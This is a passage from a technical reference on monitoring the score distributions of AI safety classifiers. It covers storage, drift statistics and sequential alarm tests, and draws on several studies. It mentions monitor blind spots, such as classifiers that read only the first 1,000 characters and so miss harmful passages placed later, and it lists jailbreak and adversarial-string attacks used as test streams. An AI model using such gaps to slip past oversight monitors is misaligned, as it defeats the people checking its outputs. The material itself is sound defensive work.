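An ordinary score can also describe the wrong text. Leong's software passed only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to the classifiers. In 200 of 300 long test prompts, the harmful passage came later, so the classifiers scored only the harmless text before it. Storing how much of each text the classifier received would have exposed this and takes almost no space.

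### Scoring everything cheaply, or scoring a sample

Running a second language model on every conversation can be expensive. For example, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises computing costs by about 25%, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. They tried to avoid most of this cost by reusing computation the main model had already done.

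A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each token it reads. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. In one version, Cunningham and colleagues calculated a score for each token and then a moving average, in which each new value was the mean of the current token's score and the previous average. The final score was the highest value the moving average reached. After a long harmless stretch of tokens scoring 0.1, two tokens scoring 0.9 would raise the average to 0.5 and then 0.7, however long the stretch was. A probe that averaged activations over the whole text did much worse, probably because a short dangerous passage had little effect on the average.

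They also retrained only the last layer of the main model as a classifier. The costs below are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' sizes confidential.

| Method | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About as good as a separate classifier costing 25% |

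These tests covered prompts about biological weapons. An operator who wants to monitor outputs or other kinds of harm would need to test the methods again.

The moving-average probe's final score is a maximum, so adding text can raise it but never lower it. If users start asking for longer answers, the score distribution may drift upward even though each paragraph is as harmless as before, so the operator should store each output's length beside its score. The probe also depends on the main model's activations, so the developer will probably have to retrain it when the main model changes, which is when a consistent measurement would be most useful.

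Another way to save money is to score only a random sample of outputs. A sample estimates the bulk of the distribution well but rare violations poorly. If 0.2% of outputs are violations, a sample of 10,000 contains about 20 of them, and that count typically varies by 4 or 5 in either direction by chance. A sample of 100,000 contains about 200, with a typical variation of about 14.

Operators can combine the two approaches. Cunningham and colleagues used a classifier that needs little compute to pick out prompts for one that needs much more, and treated all other prompts as harmless. This cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The method makes sense for blocking, but it leaves most outputs without a score from the better classifier.

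A small random sample of the rest fixes this. Suppose the cheap classifier picks out 5,000 of a million outputs. The operator runs the expensive classifier on all 5,000 and on a random 1% of the other 995,000, for a total of 14,950 outputs. Each output from the 1% sample then counts 100 times in the distribution. The result is still noisy at high scores, because a single high score in that sample adds 100 to the estimated violation count. The software also has to store each output's chance of selection so that analysts can apply the right weights later.

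Outputs selected for another purpose can't replace a random sample. For *Granite Guardian*, researchers chose the 1,000 examples for which the model's predictions were least certain and had people label them. That was a sensible way to find hard cases, but it selected for scores close to 0.5.

### Histograms

The simplest record is a list of every score. At four bytes each, a million scores take 4 MB. Even with separate scores for 12 categories of harm, a service with a million outputs a day would produce only about 18 GB a year. Many operators can store this much, and the full list lets them compute any summary later. Summaries become useful when traffic is much heavier, when scores arrive from many servers, or when privacy rules require the operator to delete records of individual outputs.

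A histogram divides the scale into bins and stores the number of scores in each. If every server uses the same bins, the operator can add up their counts to get a histogram for the whole service, and can add up hourly counts to get daily ones.

The bins should be narrow where the operator expects to need detail. For a threshold of 0.9, sensible edges might be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.88, 0.9, 0.92, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999. The low edges are roughly evenly spaced in log-odds, and the ones around 0.9 are closer together in case the threshold moves. The threshold must be an edge, or the histogram can't give an exact violation count. An operator who later wants the count above 0.87 can only bound it between the counts above 0.85 and 0.88.

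Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, stores the number of values at or below each bin edge, along with the total number and sum of the values. This suits safety scores, since the violation count is the total minus the number at or below the threshold. But the default edges in its Go library are meant for response times in seconds and run from 0.005 to 10. They include 0.5 and 1 with nothing between them, so all scores above 0.5 would fall into the same bin.

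### Quantile sketches

A histogram requires someone to choose the bins in advance. A quantile sketch is a small summary that operators can use later to estimate any quantile. It either adapts to the data or uses a general rule for its bins. Operators can merge sketches from different servers or hours. Three common types of sketch have different kinds of error.

KLL, named after its inventors Karnin, Lang and Liberty, keeps a subset of the scores. When its storage fills, it sorts the scores, discards every second one and counts each remaining one as two. It guarantees, with high probability, that the rank of an estimated quantile is off by no more than a chosen share of all outputs. The open-source data-logging library whylogs uses this method.

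That guarantee is weak for rare events. With a 1% error, the estimate may be off by 10,000 places in a million outputs, while the violations occupy only the top 2,000. The sketch could give a good median and still be useless for counting violations. Reducing the error to 0.02% would bring the estimate within 200 places, but the sketch would need roughly 50 times as much space.

A t-digest groups similar scores into clusters and stores the average and size of each. It keeps the clusters small at both ends of the distribution and allows larger ones in the middle, so it is usually much more accurate for very high and very low scores. But it has no error guarantee that holds for all data, so an operator should compare its estimates with a few days of complete scores before relying on it.

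Engineers at the monitoring company Datadog developed DDSketch, a histogram whose bins get wider in proportion to the values. To guarantee that an estimated quantile has a relative error of at most α, DDSketch sets each bin's upper edge at (1 + α)/(1 − α) times its lower edge. If α is 1%, the estimate for a true quantile of 0.01 is between 0.0099 and 0.0101.

Near 1, the same rule is far too coarse. If the true quantile is 0.99, the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.98 to 1, and only five or six bins cover the range from 0.9 to 1. Storing the log-odds of each score instead fixes this, and is possible because DDSketch also accepts negative numbers. A true score of 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9, and a 1% error in the log-odds puts the estimate between about 0.9989 and 0.9991.

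For most operators, a histogram with carefully chosen bins is probably enough. If they also keep every individual score above, say, 0.5, they will have exact data on the small share of outputs where a summary is most likely to fail.

### Separate records

If a classifier scores several kinds of harm, the operator needs to record the scores for each kind separately. If the operator stores only the highest score across categories, a fall in violent content can hide a rise in self-harm content. A low score also means little for kinds of harm the classifier doesn't cover. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm, and the model missed half of the harmful items in Hu's tests.

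Each language, each product and each model that writes outputs should also have a separate record. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.5 percentage points on responses from Llama 2 but 49.4 on responses from another model, Solar. If a company moves half its users to a new chatbot model, the classifier may score the new model's writing differently even when the content is equally safe.

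The classifier's version and prompt belong in the record for the same reason. Hu tested four models on three datasets, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in a multiple-choice prompt. In four of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the swap changed which error was more common, flagging harmless content or missing harmful content.

Many separate histograms take little storage. With 12 categories, 20 languages, five products and 20 bins, an hourly record contains 24,000 counts. However, many of these histograms will be nearly empty. The operator can merge those before analysing them, but can't split a histogram that combined several groups from the start.

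### Choosing the window

A window is the set of outputs that make up one distribution. Short windows reveal changes quickly but contain few high scores. Leong used windows of 100 and 200 scores to look for large changes in the whole distribution. At a violation rate of 0.2%, a window of 200 contains at least one violation only about a third of the time. An operator would need 50,000 outputs to expect 100 violations at that rate.

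Windows also have to allow for regular cycles in traffic. Suppose 0.1% of outputs from an office assistant and 0.4% of outputs from a storytelling app are violations. On weekdays the assistant produces 80% of the outputs, so the overall rate is 0.16%. At weekends it produces only 40%, and the rate rises to 0.28%. An operator who compares Saturday with Friday will see a 75% increase every week, although neither product has changed.

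The easiest solution is to store hourly histograms and combine them as needed. Comparing this Saturday with last Saturday, or one full week with another, removes the weekly cycle. Holidays and school terms will still cause some differences.

### Choosing the reference

The reference period can stay fixed or move forward with time. Leong's main experiment used a fixed reference, the first 100 or 200 scores in each stream. This prevents gradual changes from becoming part of what counts as normal. But that is too few scores for rare violations. If violations occur at a rate of 0.2%, there is an 82% chance that 100 scores contain none.

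A rolling reference, such as the previous four weeks, adapts to new users and features but can hide slow changes. If the violation rate rises by 2% a week, a comparison with the previous week will show only a 2% increase, while a comparison with a frozen reference will show after a year that the rate has nearly tripled. Operators should probably keep both, and use the rolling one to notice sudden changes.

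A frozen reference must also resemble real traffic. Leong set up a monitor on harmless prompts from one source and then tested it on harmless prompts from several, and its false-alarm rate rose more than fivefold. For a service with a strong weekly cycle, the reference should cover at least several full weeks.

When the operator replaces the classifier, the old reference no longer applies. Running both versions on the same traffic for a few weeks shows how much of the change in scores comes from the classifier. If the operator has kept a random sample of the original outputs, it can also score those with the new classifier to create a new reference for the original period. Rescoring requires the text of the outputs, so the operator has to decide at the start whether privacy rules allow it to keep some.

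## Comparing one period with another

An operator with score distributions from two periods has to decide how different they are. Charts help, but a service with 12 harm categories, 20 languages and five products would have 1,200 to inspect every period. Statisticians therefore use distances, which reduce the difference between two distributions to one number. Each distance is insensitive to some kinds of change, and the operator needs to know which ones.

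The calculations below use the five-bin example from earlier, in which the share of outputs scoring below 0.1 fell from 90% to 86%, the three middle bins grew, and violations stayed at 0.2%.

### Four distances

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic* is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With F(s) for the reference period and G(s) for the current one:

KS = the maximum over all s of |F(s) − G(s)|

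In the example, the gap is 4 percentage points at a score of 0.1, 2 points at 0.3, 0.8 points at 0.6 and zero at 0.9, so KS is 0.040. The violation rate therefore changed by at most 4 points at any threshold on a bin edge. KS depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for raw scores and log-odds.

The *population stability index* (PSI) compares the share of outputs in each bin. If pᵢ is the reference share of bin i and qᵢ is its current share:

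PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The five bins contribute 0.0018, 0.0058, 0.0047, 0.0038 and 0, for a total of about 0.016. The 0.6–0.9 bin contributes twice as much as the lowest bin, although its share changed by only 0.8 points, compared with 4 for the lowest bin. The logarithm depends on relative change, and 0.8 points is a large increase for a bin that started at 1.3%. If a bin was empty in the reference period and now contains outputs, PSI is infinite, so operators have to merge such bins or add a small number to every count.

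*Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids this problem by comparing each period with the average of the two. If mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, or about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap. In the example it is 0.0020. For small changes it is about one eighth of PSI, so the two usually lead to the same conclusion. But Machine Learning Reference's *Population stability index, (Jeffreys distance, PSI)* points out that PSI responds much more to a rare event. Suppose 1 in 100,000 outputs used to score above 0.9 and now 1 in 100 does. PSI is then about 0.069, or 20 times the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Some software uses base-2 logarithms or reports the square root, so operators should check which version theirs uses before comparing their figures with anyone else's.

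*Wasserstein distance* takes into account how far scores move. It is the area between the two cumulative distributions:

W = ∫ |F(s) − G(s)| ds, from s = 0 to s = 1

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that outputs would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, placing every output at the midpoint of its bin gives 0.04 × 0.15 + 0.02 × 0.25 + 0.008 × 0.30, or about 0.013. This is also the rise in the mean score, because all the changes go in the same direction. If some scores rose and others fell, the mean might not change, but the Wasserstein distance would still be above zero.

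Unlike the KS statistic, Wasserstein distance depends on the scale used for the scores. On raw scores, changes among very low scores barely affect it, so an operator who cares about those changes should use log-odds. An operator who cares mostly about movement towards the threshold may prefer raw scores.

The table compares the original example with three simpler changes to the same reference distribution.

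| Change from the reference period | KS | PSI | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five-bin example | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.0020 | 0.013 |
| 4% of outputs move from 0–0.1 to 0.1–0.3 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.0028 | 0.006 |
| 4% of outputs move from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1 | 0.040 | 0.124 | 0.0114 | 0.036 |
| 0.2% of outputs move from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1 | 0.002 | 0.0014 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

KS is the same in the first three rows, even though violations become 21 times as common in the third. Wasserstein distance separates these cases well. But none of the four distances can replace the violation count. In the last row violations double, yet all four distances are tiny because so few outputs moved. A KS test would need about 920,000 outputs per period to show this change as statistically significant, while a test on the violation count would need about 5,700.

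### Comparing the texts themselves

The score distribution can stay the same while the texts behind it change. To detect this, an operator can compare embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a classifier computes from each text before it produces a score. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a common distance for this purpose. It requires a measure of similarity between two embeddings x and y, usually:

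k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²)

This similarity is 1 when the embeddings are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart, and σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference period, plus the average similarity within the current period, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the periods contain the same kinds of text, an output is about as similar to outputs from the other period as to those from its own, so the squared MMD is close to zero.

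Leong tested MMD on 120 streams of prompts that switched from harmless prompts to a different set. MMD detected the change in all 120 using the first 100 prompts after the switch. It raised false alarms in 0% to 10% of unchanged windows, depending on the classifier, but these rates are rough because each classifier had only 30 windows. MMD can take a lot of computation because it compares every pair of outputs. Two periods of 10,000 outputs contain about 200 million pairs, so an operator would probably compute it on a sample.

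### Why the KS test and the PSI rule disagree

Suppose the five-bin example comes from 10,000 outputs per period. A standard approximation gives the value that KS exceeds by chance only 5% of the time when nothing has changed. For n outputs in one period and m in the other:

critical value = 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

For two periods of 10,000 scores each, the critical value is about 0.019. The observed KS of 0.040 is more than twice that, so the change is clearly significant. The formula assumes continuous scores, and Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) note in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* that with binned data the correct critical value depends on the reference distribution. But the largest gap at the bin edges can't exceed the largest gap anywhere on the scale, so using the formula on binned scores makes a false alarm less likely.

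Banks commonly take no action when PSI is below 0.10, investigate when it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model when it is above 0.25. By this rule of thumb, a bank would take no action on the example's PSI of 0.016.

The two results are compatible because the KS test shows that chance is a poor explanation for the difference, while the PSI rule is a judgement about whether the difference is large enough to matter. PSI can also be tested for significance. For two periods of n outputs each, its critical value is approximately 2/n times the chi-square critical value with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bins. With five bins and 10,000 outputs per period, that is 0.0019, so a PSI of 0.016 is also highly significant.

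Potgieter and colleagues trace the rule to Edward Lewis's 1994 book *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, where the figures appear in an example about whether loan applicants still resemble those the bank used to build its scoring model. Lewis did not derive them from a statistical test. In the doctoral dissertation *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) points out that people use the figures without reference to how often they cause false alarms or missed changes.

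The rule works badly with small samples. In one of Potgieter and colleagues' examples, 50 borrowers fall into five categories that should each contain 10. Counts of 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14 give a PSI of 0.227, so under the rule the bank should investigate. If one borrower moves from the first category to the second, PSI rises to 0.310 and the bank should consider rebuilding its model.

Potgieter and colleagues also simulated samples from ten equally common categories. With 50 borrowers per sample and no change in the population, PSI reached 0.25 in about 24% of samples. When they changed the population so that its true PSI was 0.1, PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500. They treat the result for samples of 500 as a failure to detect a moderate change, which seems a little harsh because a true PSI of 0.1 is well below 0.25 and arguably shouldn't trigger a rebuild.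 Still, the same change can lead to opposite decisions at different sample sizes, which is a bad sign.

For safety scores, the bigger problem is that 0.10 is far too high. If all the changes in the five-bin example continued in the same proportions, PSI wouldn't reach 0.10 until the share of outputs scoring between 0.6 and 0.9 had risen from 1.3% to about 3.5%. If outputs instead moved straight from the lowest bin to the highest, the violation rate could rise eighteenfold, from 0.2% to about 3.6%, before PSI reached the threshold for investigation. That threshold may be reasonable for a bank with borrowers spread fairly evenly over its categories, but it is unsuitable for an operator whose most important bin contains 0.2% of outputs.

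PSI and KS can also disagree because PSI ignores the order of the bins. Potgieter and colleagues analysed six sets of loan data, each with 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories that should have been equally common. In one set, every category was within 55 of its expected 500 borrowers, and PSI was 0.0025. A chi-square test on that PSI would not be significant at 5%, but the KS test gave a p-value below 0.001. The first eight categories all had slightly too few borrowers and the last ten slightly too many, so the differences added up in the cumulative distribution. KS is therefore better at detecting a small, consistent drift towards higher scores.

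### When everything is significant

The critical value for KS falls as the number of outputs grows. The table shows it for two periods of equal size, along with the critical value for PSI with five bins.

| Outputs per period | KS critical value (5%) | PSI critical value (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| 100,000 | 0.0061 | 0.00019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.000019 |
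| 10,000,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0000019 |

With a million outputs per period, a fall from 90.0% to 89.8% in the share scoring below 0.1 is statistically significant. A school holiday, a popular news story or a new button in the app could easily cause that. The test assumes that the two periods have exactly the same distribution if nothing has changed, but no two weeks of real traffic do. With enough outputs, the test will therefore detect some difference nearly every time.

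Researchers in other fields have the same problem. *Too Big to Fail* surveyed information systems studies, often with samples well over 10,000. It warns that p-values quickly approach zero in very large samples, even for results of no practical importance, and found that many papers still relied only on a low p-value and the direction of the effect.

Spanos (2023) argues that lowering the significance level as samples grow can ease the problem but doesn't solve it, and the KS formula shows why. Moving from a 5% level to one in a million only raises the multiplier from 1.36 to about 2.69. With a million outputs per period, the critical value rises from 0.0019 to 0.0038, which is still a trivial difference.

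The formulas also assume that all outputs are independent, which outputs from the same conversation are not. If the design effect described earlier is 4, then 10,000 outputs are equivalent to only 2,500 independent ones, and the KS critical value doubles to about 0.038. The five-bin change would then be barely significant. An operator can instead use a permutation test, which shuffles whole conversations between the two periods many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the change is significant at the 5% level. This works for all the distances above, including Wasserstein distance and MMD, but trivial changes can still be significant.

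### Setting a minimum change

The operator has to decide in advance how large a change must be to warrant investigation. Potgieter and colleagues build this threshold into the test itself, which checks whether any category's share has changed by more than a tolerance, δ, rather than whether the distribution has changed at all. A second, larger tolerance marks the point where a bank should rebuild its model, which gives a green, amber and red system.

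The idea is good, but the details don't suit safety scores. The tolerance, δ, can't exceed the smallest reference share, which is 0.2% in the five-bin example. An operator therefore couldn't choose to ignore a 1-point change in the lowest bin, even though that bin contains 90% of outputs. The recommended formula also ties δ to the sampling error of the smallest category. With the settings in the paper's examples, δ would be about 0.03 percentage points at 10,000 outputs and 0.003 points at a million. Because the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows, much of the original problem returns.

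A simpler approach is to choose the smallest KS worth investigating and compare it with the observed KS minus the critical value. With 10,000 outputs per period, the true KS in the example is probably at least 0.040 − 0.019 = 0.021, just above a minimum of 0.02. With a million outputs, the lower limit would be about 0.038, well above that minimum. An observed KS of 0.003 from a million outputs would be significant, but the operator could ignore it because the true value would almost certainly be below 0.005.

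Past traffic can help the operator choose the minimum. Suppose KS between consecutive weeks never exceeded 0.015 in a year with no known problems. A minimum of 0.02 would have caused no alarms that year. But this method only shows which changes are unusual, and those can be harmless. If the operator has labels for a sample of outputs, it is better to base the minimum on how much extra harm a change could represent.

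A single minimum KS for investigating changes won't work for the whole score scale. A doubling of violations produces a KS of only 0.002, so a minimum of 0.02 would miss it. The highest scores need their own, much smaller minimum.

### Evidence from image classifiers

In *Failing Loudly*, an early study, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to detect changes in a model's data. They used sets of small images, mainly handwritten digits and photographs of objects, and changed the sets by adding noise to some images, rotating some, altering pixels to fool a classifier, or removing one class. They then used several methods to reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers, and tested whether the lists from the original and changed sets had different distributions.

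The most successful method overall took an ordinary image classifier already trained to recognise the objects, ran a KS test on its scores for each class, and corrected for the number of tests. A version that used only the classifier's final answers, and compared them with a chi-square test, did much worse.

| Test images | Changes detected from full scores | Changes detected from final answers only |
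|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 22% |
| 500 | 65% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 57% |

This is useful evidence for keeping scores, since both versions started from the same classifier. But the two versions used different statistical tests, so the lost information may not explain the whole gap. MMD had no clear advantage either. Its best variant detected 61% of changes at 1,000 images, and Rabanser and colleagues didn't run it on larger samples because of the computation required.

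Changes that affected few images were much harder to detect. With 1,000 images, the full-score method detected 84% of changes that affected every image, but only 54% of those that affected 10% of images. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 66% of the changes that affected 10%. In most safety monitoring, a change affecting 10% of outputs would be very large.

Rabanser and colleagues also found a statistically significant but harmless difference in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. MNIST comes divided into training and test images, which researchers usually treat as random samples from the same source. Their statistical tests detected a difference between the two sets. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred. For the sixes alone, the p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not noticeably reduce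 the classifier's accuracy.

These experiments are old and used images instead of text. They also tested fixed sets of images, so they don't show how well a monitor would work on continuous traffic.

### Evidence from safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment is closer to the task in this reference. It covered 800 combinations of four safety classifiers, five types of change, 20 random seeds and two window sizes (100 and 200 prompts). Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different set:

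- harmful prompts reworded by a language model
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages placed inside long harmless texts
- jailbreak prompts from public collections
- harmful prompts with a string of characters designed to fool a classifier

After each new prompt, the monitor calculated the KS statistic between its fixed reference and the most recent window. Leong counted a detection as valid only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream of harmless prompts caused no alarm.

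The monitor made valid detections in 694 of the 800 combinations (86.8%). It eventually raised an alarm on every changed stream, so the other 106 combinations failed only because of false alarms. In 68 of them, the monitor raised an alarm before the change, and in 45 it raised one on the matching harmless stream (seven had both problems). Valid detections came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change with a window of 100, and 45.6 prompts after it with a window of 200.

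The false-alarm rate, measured per stream of 500 harmless prompts, was 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard 3, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. These figures may be too low because the matching streams all contained the same 500 prompts, which Leong had also used to set the alarm threshold.

How quickly the monitor detected a change depended on both the classifier and the type of change. For reworded prompts, the average delay was 28 prompts with DeBERTa but 86 with ShieldGemma. For prompts with the added strings, it was 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma. An operator therefore can't assume that a KS threshold or delay measured on one classifier will apply to another.

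A larger reference sample also improved detection. In a separate test with DeBERTa, reworded harmful prompts gradually replaced about 30% of the prompts. With 100 reference scores, the alarm threshold was a KS statistic of 0.292, and the monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams. With 500, the threshold fell to 0.187, and the monitor detected the change in all 10.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single-author preprint, and the classifiers scored prompts, not a chatbot's outputs. The changes were also easy to detect, because nearly all the streams went abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is roughly the difference a safety classifier is trained to recognise. The long texts were an exception because they were cut off at 1,000 characters, so the monitor was mostly detecting the harmless text around the harmful passages.

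These changes were large enough to cause an alarm after an average of 40 new prompts, when a window of 100 still contained 60 old ones. In the five-bin example, KS would be only about 0.040 even if every output in the window came from the new period, which is less than a quarter of the lower threshold in Leong's DeBERTa test. An operator would need at least 2,300 outputs in each period to find a change of that size, and more to detect it reliably.

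## Raising an alarm on a continuous stream

The tests in the previous section compare two periods once. A monitor repeats the comparison every day, or after every output, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Repeating a 5% test

Suppose an operator tests each day's scores at the 5% significance level and nothing about the service changes. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90. Running the test separately on each of the 1,200 combinations of harm category, language and product from the earlier example would produce about 60 false alarms a day on average.

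If the operator tests all the data collected so far, instead of one day's data, successive tests share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly. But they still accumulate. For a 5% test of a mean, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 equally spaced tests of a growing sample and about 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% if the operator keeps testing indefinitely.

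The operator could make the test stricter by dividing its 5% significance level by 365, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in a year of daily tests below 5%. But a day's mean would then have to be 3.8 standard errors from the reference to raise an alarm, instead of 1.96. If the mean rose by one standard error and stayed there, the operator would wait about 400 days on average for an alarm, because each test uses only one day's scores.

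In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a discussion article for statisticians, Xie (2026) argues that methods designed for data that arrives continuously should become central tools for monitoring deployed language models. These methods calculate a statistic from the scores so far and raise an alarm when it passes a limit. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. The article contains no experiments, so evidence for any particular method has to come from other work.

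A guarantee about false alarms can either limit the chance that the monitor ever raises one or set a minimum for the *average run length*, the average number of outputs (or days) before a false alarm. For a service that runs for years, the average run length is usually more practical, because the operator can match it to the number of alarms staff have time to investigate.

### CUSUM and EWMA

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. It adds up small excesses until they amount to something:

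C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t could be the mean log-odds on day t minus the mean for the reference period, divided by the standard deviation of the daily means in that period. The allowance, k, is usually half the smallest shift the operator wants to detect quickly. C starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when C passes a limit, h.

On an ordinary day z_t is close to zero, so subtracting k pulls C down. The maximum in the formula keeps C from going below zero. Without it, a long run of low scores would build up a negative total that could hide a later rise. This CUSUM detects only increases, so an operator who also wants to detect decreases has to run a second one with −z_t.

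The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a running average that gives recent days more weight:

E_t = λz_t + (1 − λ)E_{t−1}

With λ = 0.1, today's value gets 10% of the weight, yesterday's 9% and the previous day's 8.1%. The last seven days account for just over half the weight. A smaller λ spreads the weight over more days, which helps detect small shifts but delays the response to large ones.

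The table shows both methods on ten days of invented data. The CUSUM has k = 0.5 and a limit of 5, and the EWMA has λ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.65.

| Day | z | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.61 |
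| 10 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 0.67 |

No single day reaches 1.96, so a daily 5% test would raise no alarm. Both the CUSUM and the EWMA pass their limits on day 10. The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the start of the change. It was last at zero on day 2, so the scores probably began to rise around day 3.

If daily values are independent and normally distributed, this CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every 930 days. When the mean rises by one unit of z and stays there, the CUSUM takes about 10 days to raise an alarm. A test of each day's value alone, with the same false-alarm rate, takes about 52 days. The single-day test is faster for a sudden rise of four units, taking 1.2 days on average compared with about two for the CUSUM. The EWMA performs much like the CUSUM here, so choosing between them matters less than running one of them alongside a daily test.

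These figures depend heavily on the reference mean. If the operator's estimate is too low by a quarter of a unit, every z is a quarter too high, and the average time between false alarms falls from 930 days to about 140. An estimate from 16 days of traffic would typically be wrong by a quarter of a unit in either direction, so an operator with only a few weeks of data cannot expect false alarms to be as rare as the textbook figure.

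The formulas also work on individual outputs instead of daily means, which can shorten the delay. But dependence between outputs from the same conversation, which Xie also stresses, is again a problem. A conversation with 20 outputs that each have a z of 1 adds 10 to a CUSUM with k = 0.5, which is twice the limit in the example. The operator can avoid this by entering one value per conversation.

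### Testing by betting

The limits for CUSUM and EWMA usually come from an assumed distribution or from simulation. Testing by betting can control false alarms without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution.

An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Before seeing each new score, the bettor chooses a rule that turns the score into a multiplier for the wealth. The rule must be fair, meaning the multiplier averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

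For example, an operator might give the same prompts to an old and a new version of a chatbot, score both replies, and multiply the wealth by:

1 + 0.5 × (new score − old score)

If the old reply scores 0.10 and the new one 0.30, the multiplier is 1.10. If the next pair of scores is reversed, the multiplier is 0.90 and the wealth falls to 0.99. When the two versions behave alike, gains and losses balance on average, and the wealth usually shrinks slowly. The wealth grows when the new version's scores are higher often enough.

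Raising the alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α. With α = 0.05, the limit is 20. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20, and let p be the chance of this happening when nothing has changed. The bettor's average final wealth is then at least 20p. A fair game that starts with 1 can't produce an average above 1, so p is at most 1/20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often the operator checks the wealth.

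If the wealth grows at an average compound rate of g per pair after a change, the number of pairs before an alarm is about:

n = ln(1/α) / ln(1 + g)

At α = 0.05 and growth of 1% per pair, this is ln 20 / ln 1.01, or about 301 pairs. At 0.1% growth, it is about 3,000. Lowering α to 0.01 increases the number relatively little, from 301 to about 463 at 1% growth.

The delay therefore depends on the size of the change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used a betting test with α = 0.05 to check whether a reseller of language model access was providing the advertised model. On average, the test needed about 28 queries to detect a different-sized model from the same family and about 68 to detect an unrelated model. When the only difference was a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, the test raised an alarm within 200 queries in fewer than 1% of runs.

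The bettor must choose each bet before seeing the score. This is easy to get wrong in software. While correcting the code for an earlier version of the paper, Leong tried a betting test whose bet depended partly on the current score. In a simulation with a fair coin, the average wealth after one toss was 1.5 instead of 1, and the test raised a false alarm in 40% of runs of 500 tosses. With bets based only on earlier tosses, the false alarm rate was 0.7%. None of the paper's published results came from the faulty test.

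A fair bet also requires knowing the reference distribution, or at least its mean. Leong simulated streams of 500 harmless scores with α = 0.05. When the test used the true mean, the false-alarm rate per stream was 0.0% to 0.8%, depending on the classifier. It rose to 1.0% to 4.5% when the mean was estimated from 500 scores, and was 0.2% to 2.2% when it was estimated from 2,000. These rates are below 5%, but the streams were short. Over a longer stream, if the estimate is slightly wrong in the direction the bettor favours, a small unfair gain on each score can eventually raise the wealth to 20.

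An operator also has to check whether α, the limit on false alarms, applies to each response or to the whole stream. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes a betting test that follows one response at a time as the model works through its steps. If α is 5%, this test allows false alarms on up to 50,000 in a million harmless responses. The same limit applied to a stream of a million outputs allows a 5% chance of a false alarm anywhere in the stream.

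### Comparing a changed model with its baseline

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that uses betting to check whether a language model still behaves like an earlier version of itself. The test sends each prompt to both versions, and a classifier scores each reply between 0 and 1. Since both versions receive the same prompts, a change in what users ask can't explain a difference in scores.

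A small neural network, φ, sets the bets. It turns each score into a number between −½ and ½, and the multiplier for a pair of replies is:

[1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(current score)] / e^ε

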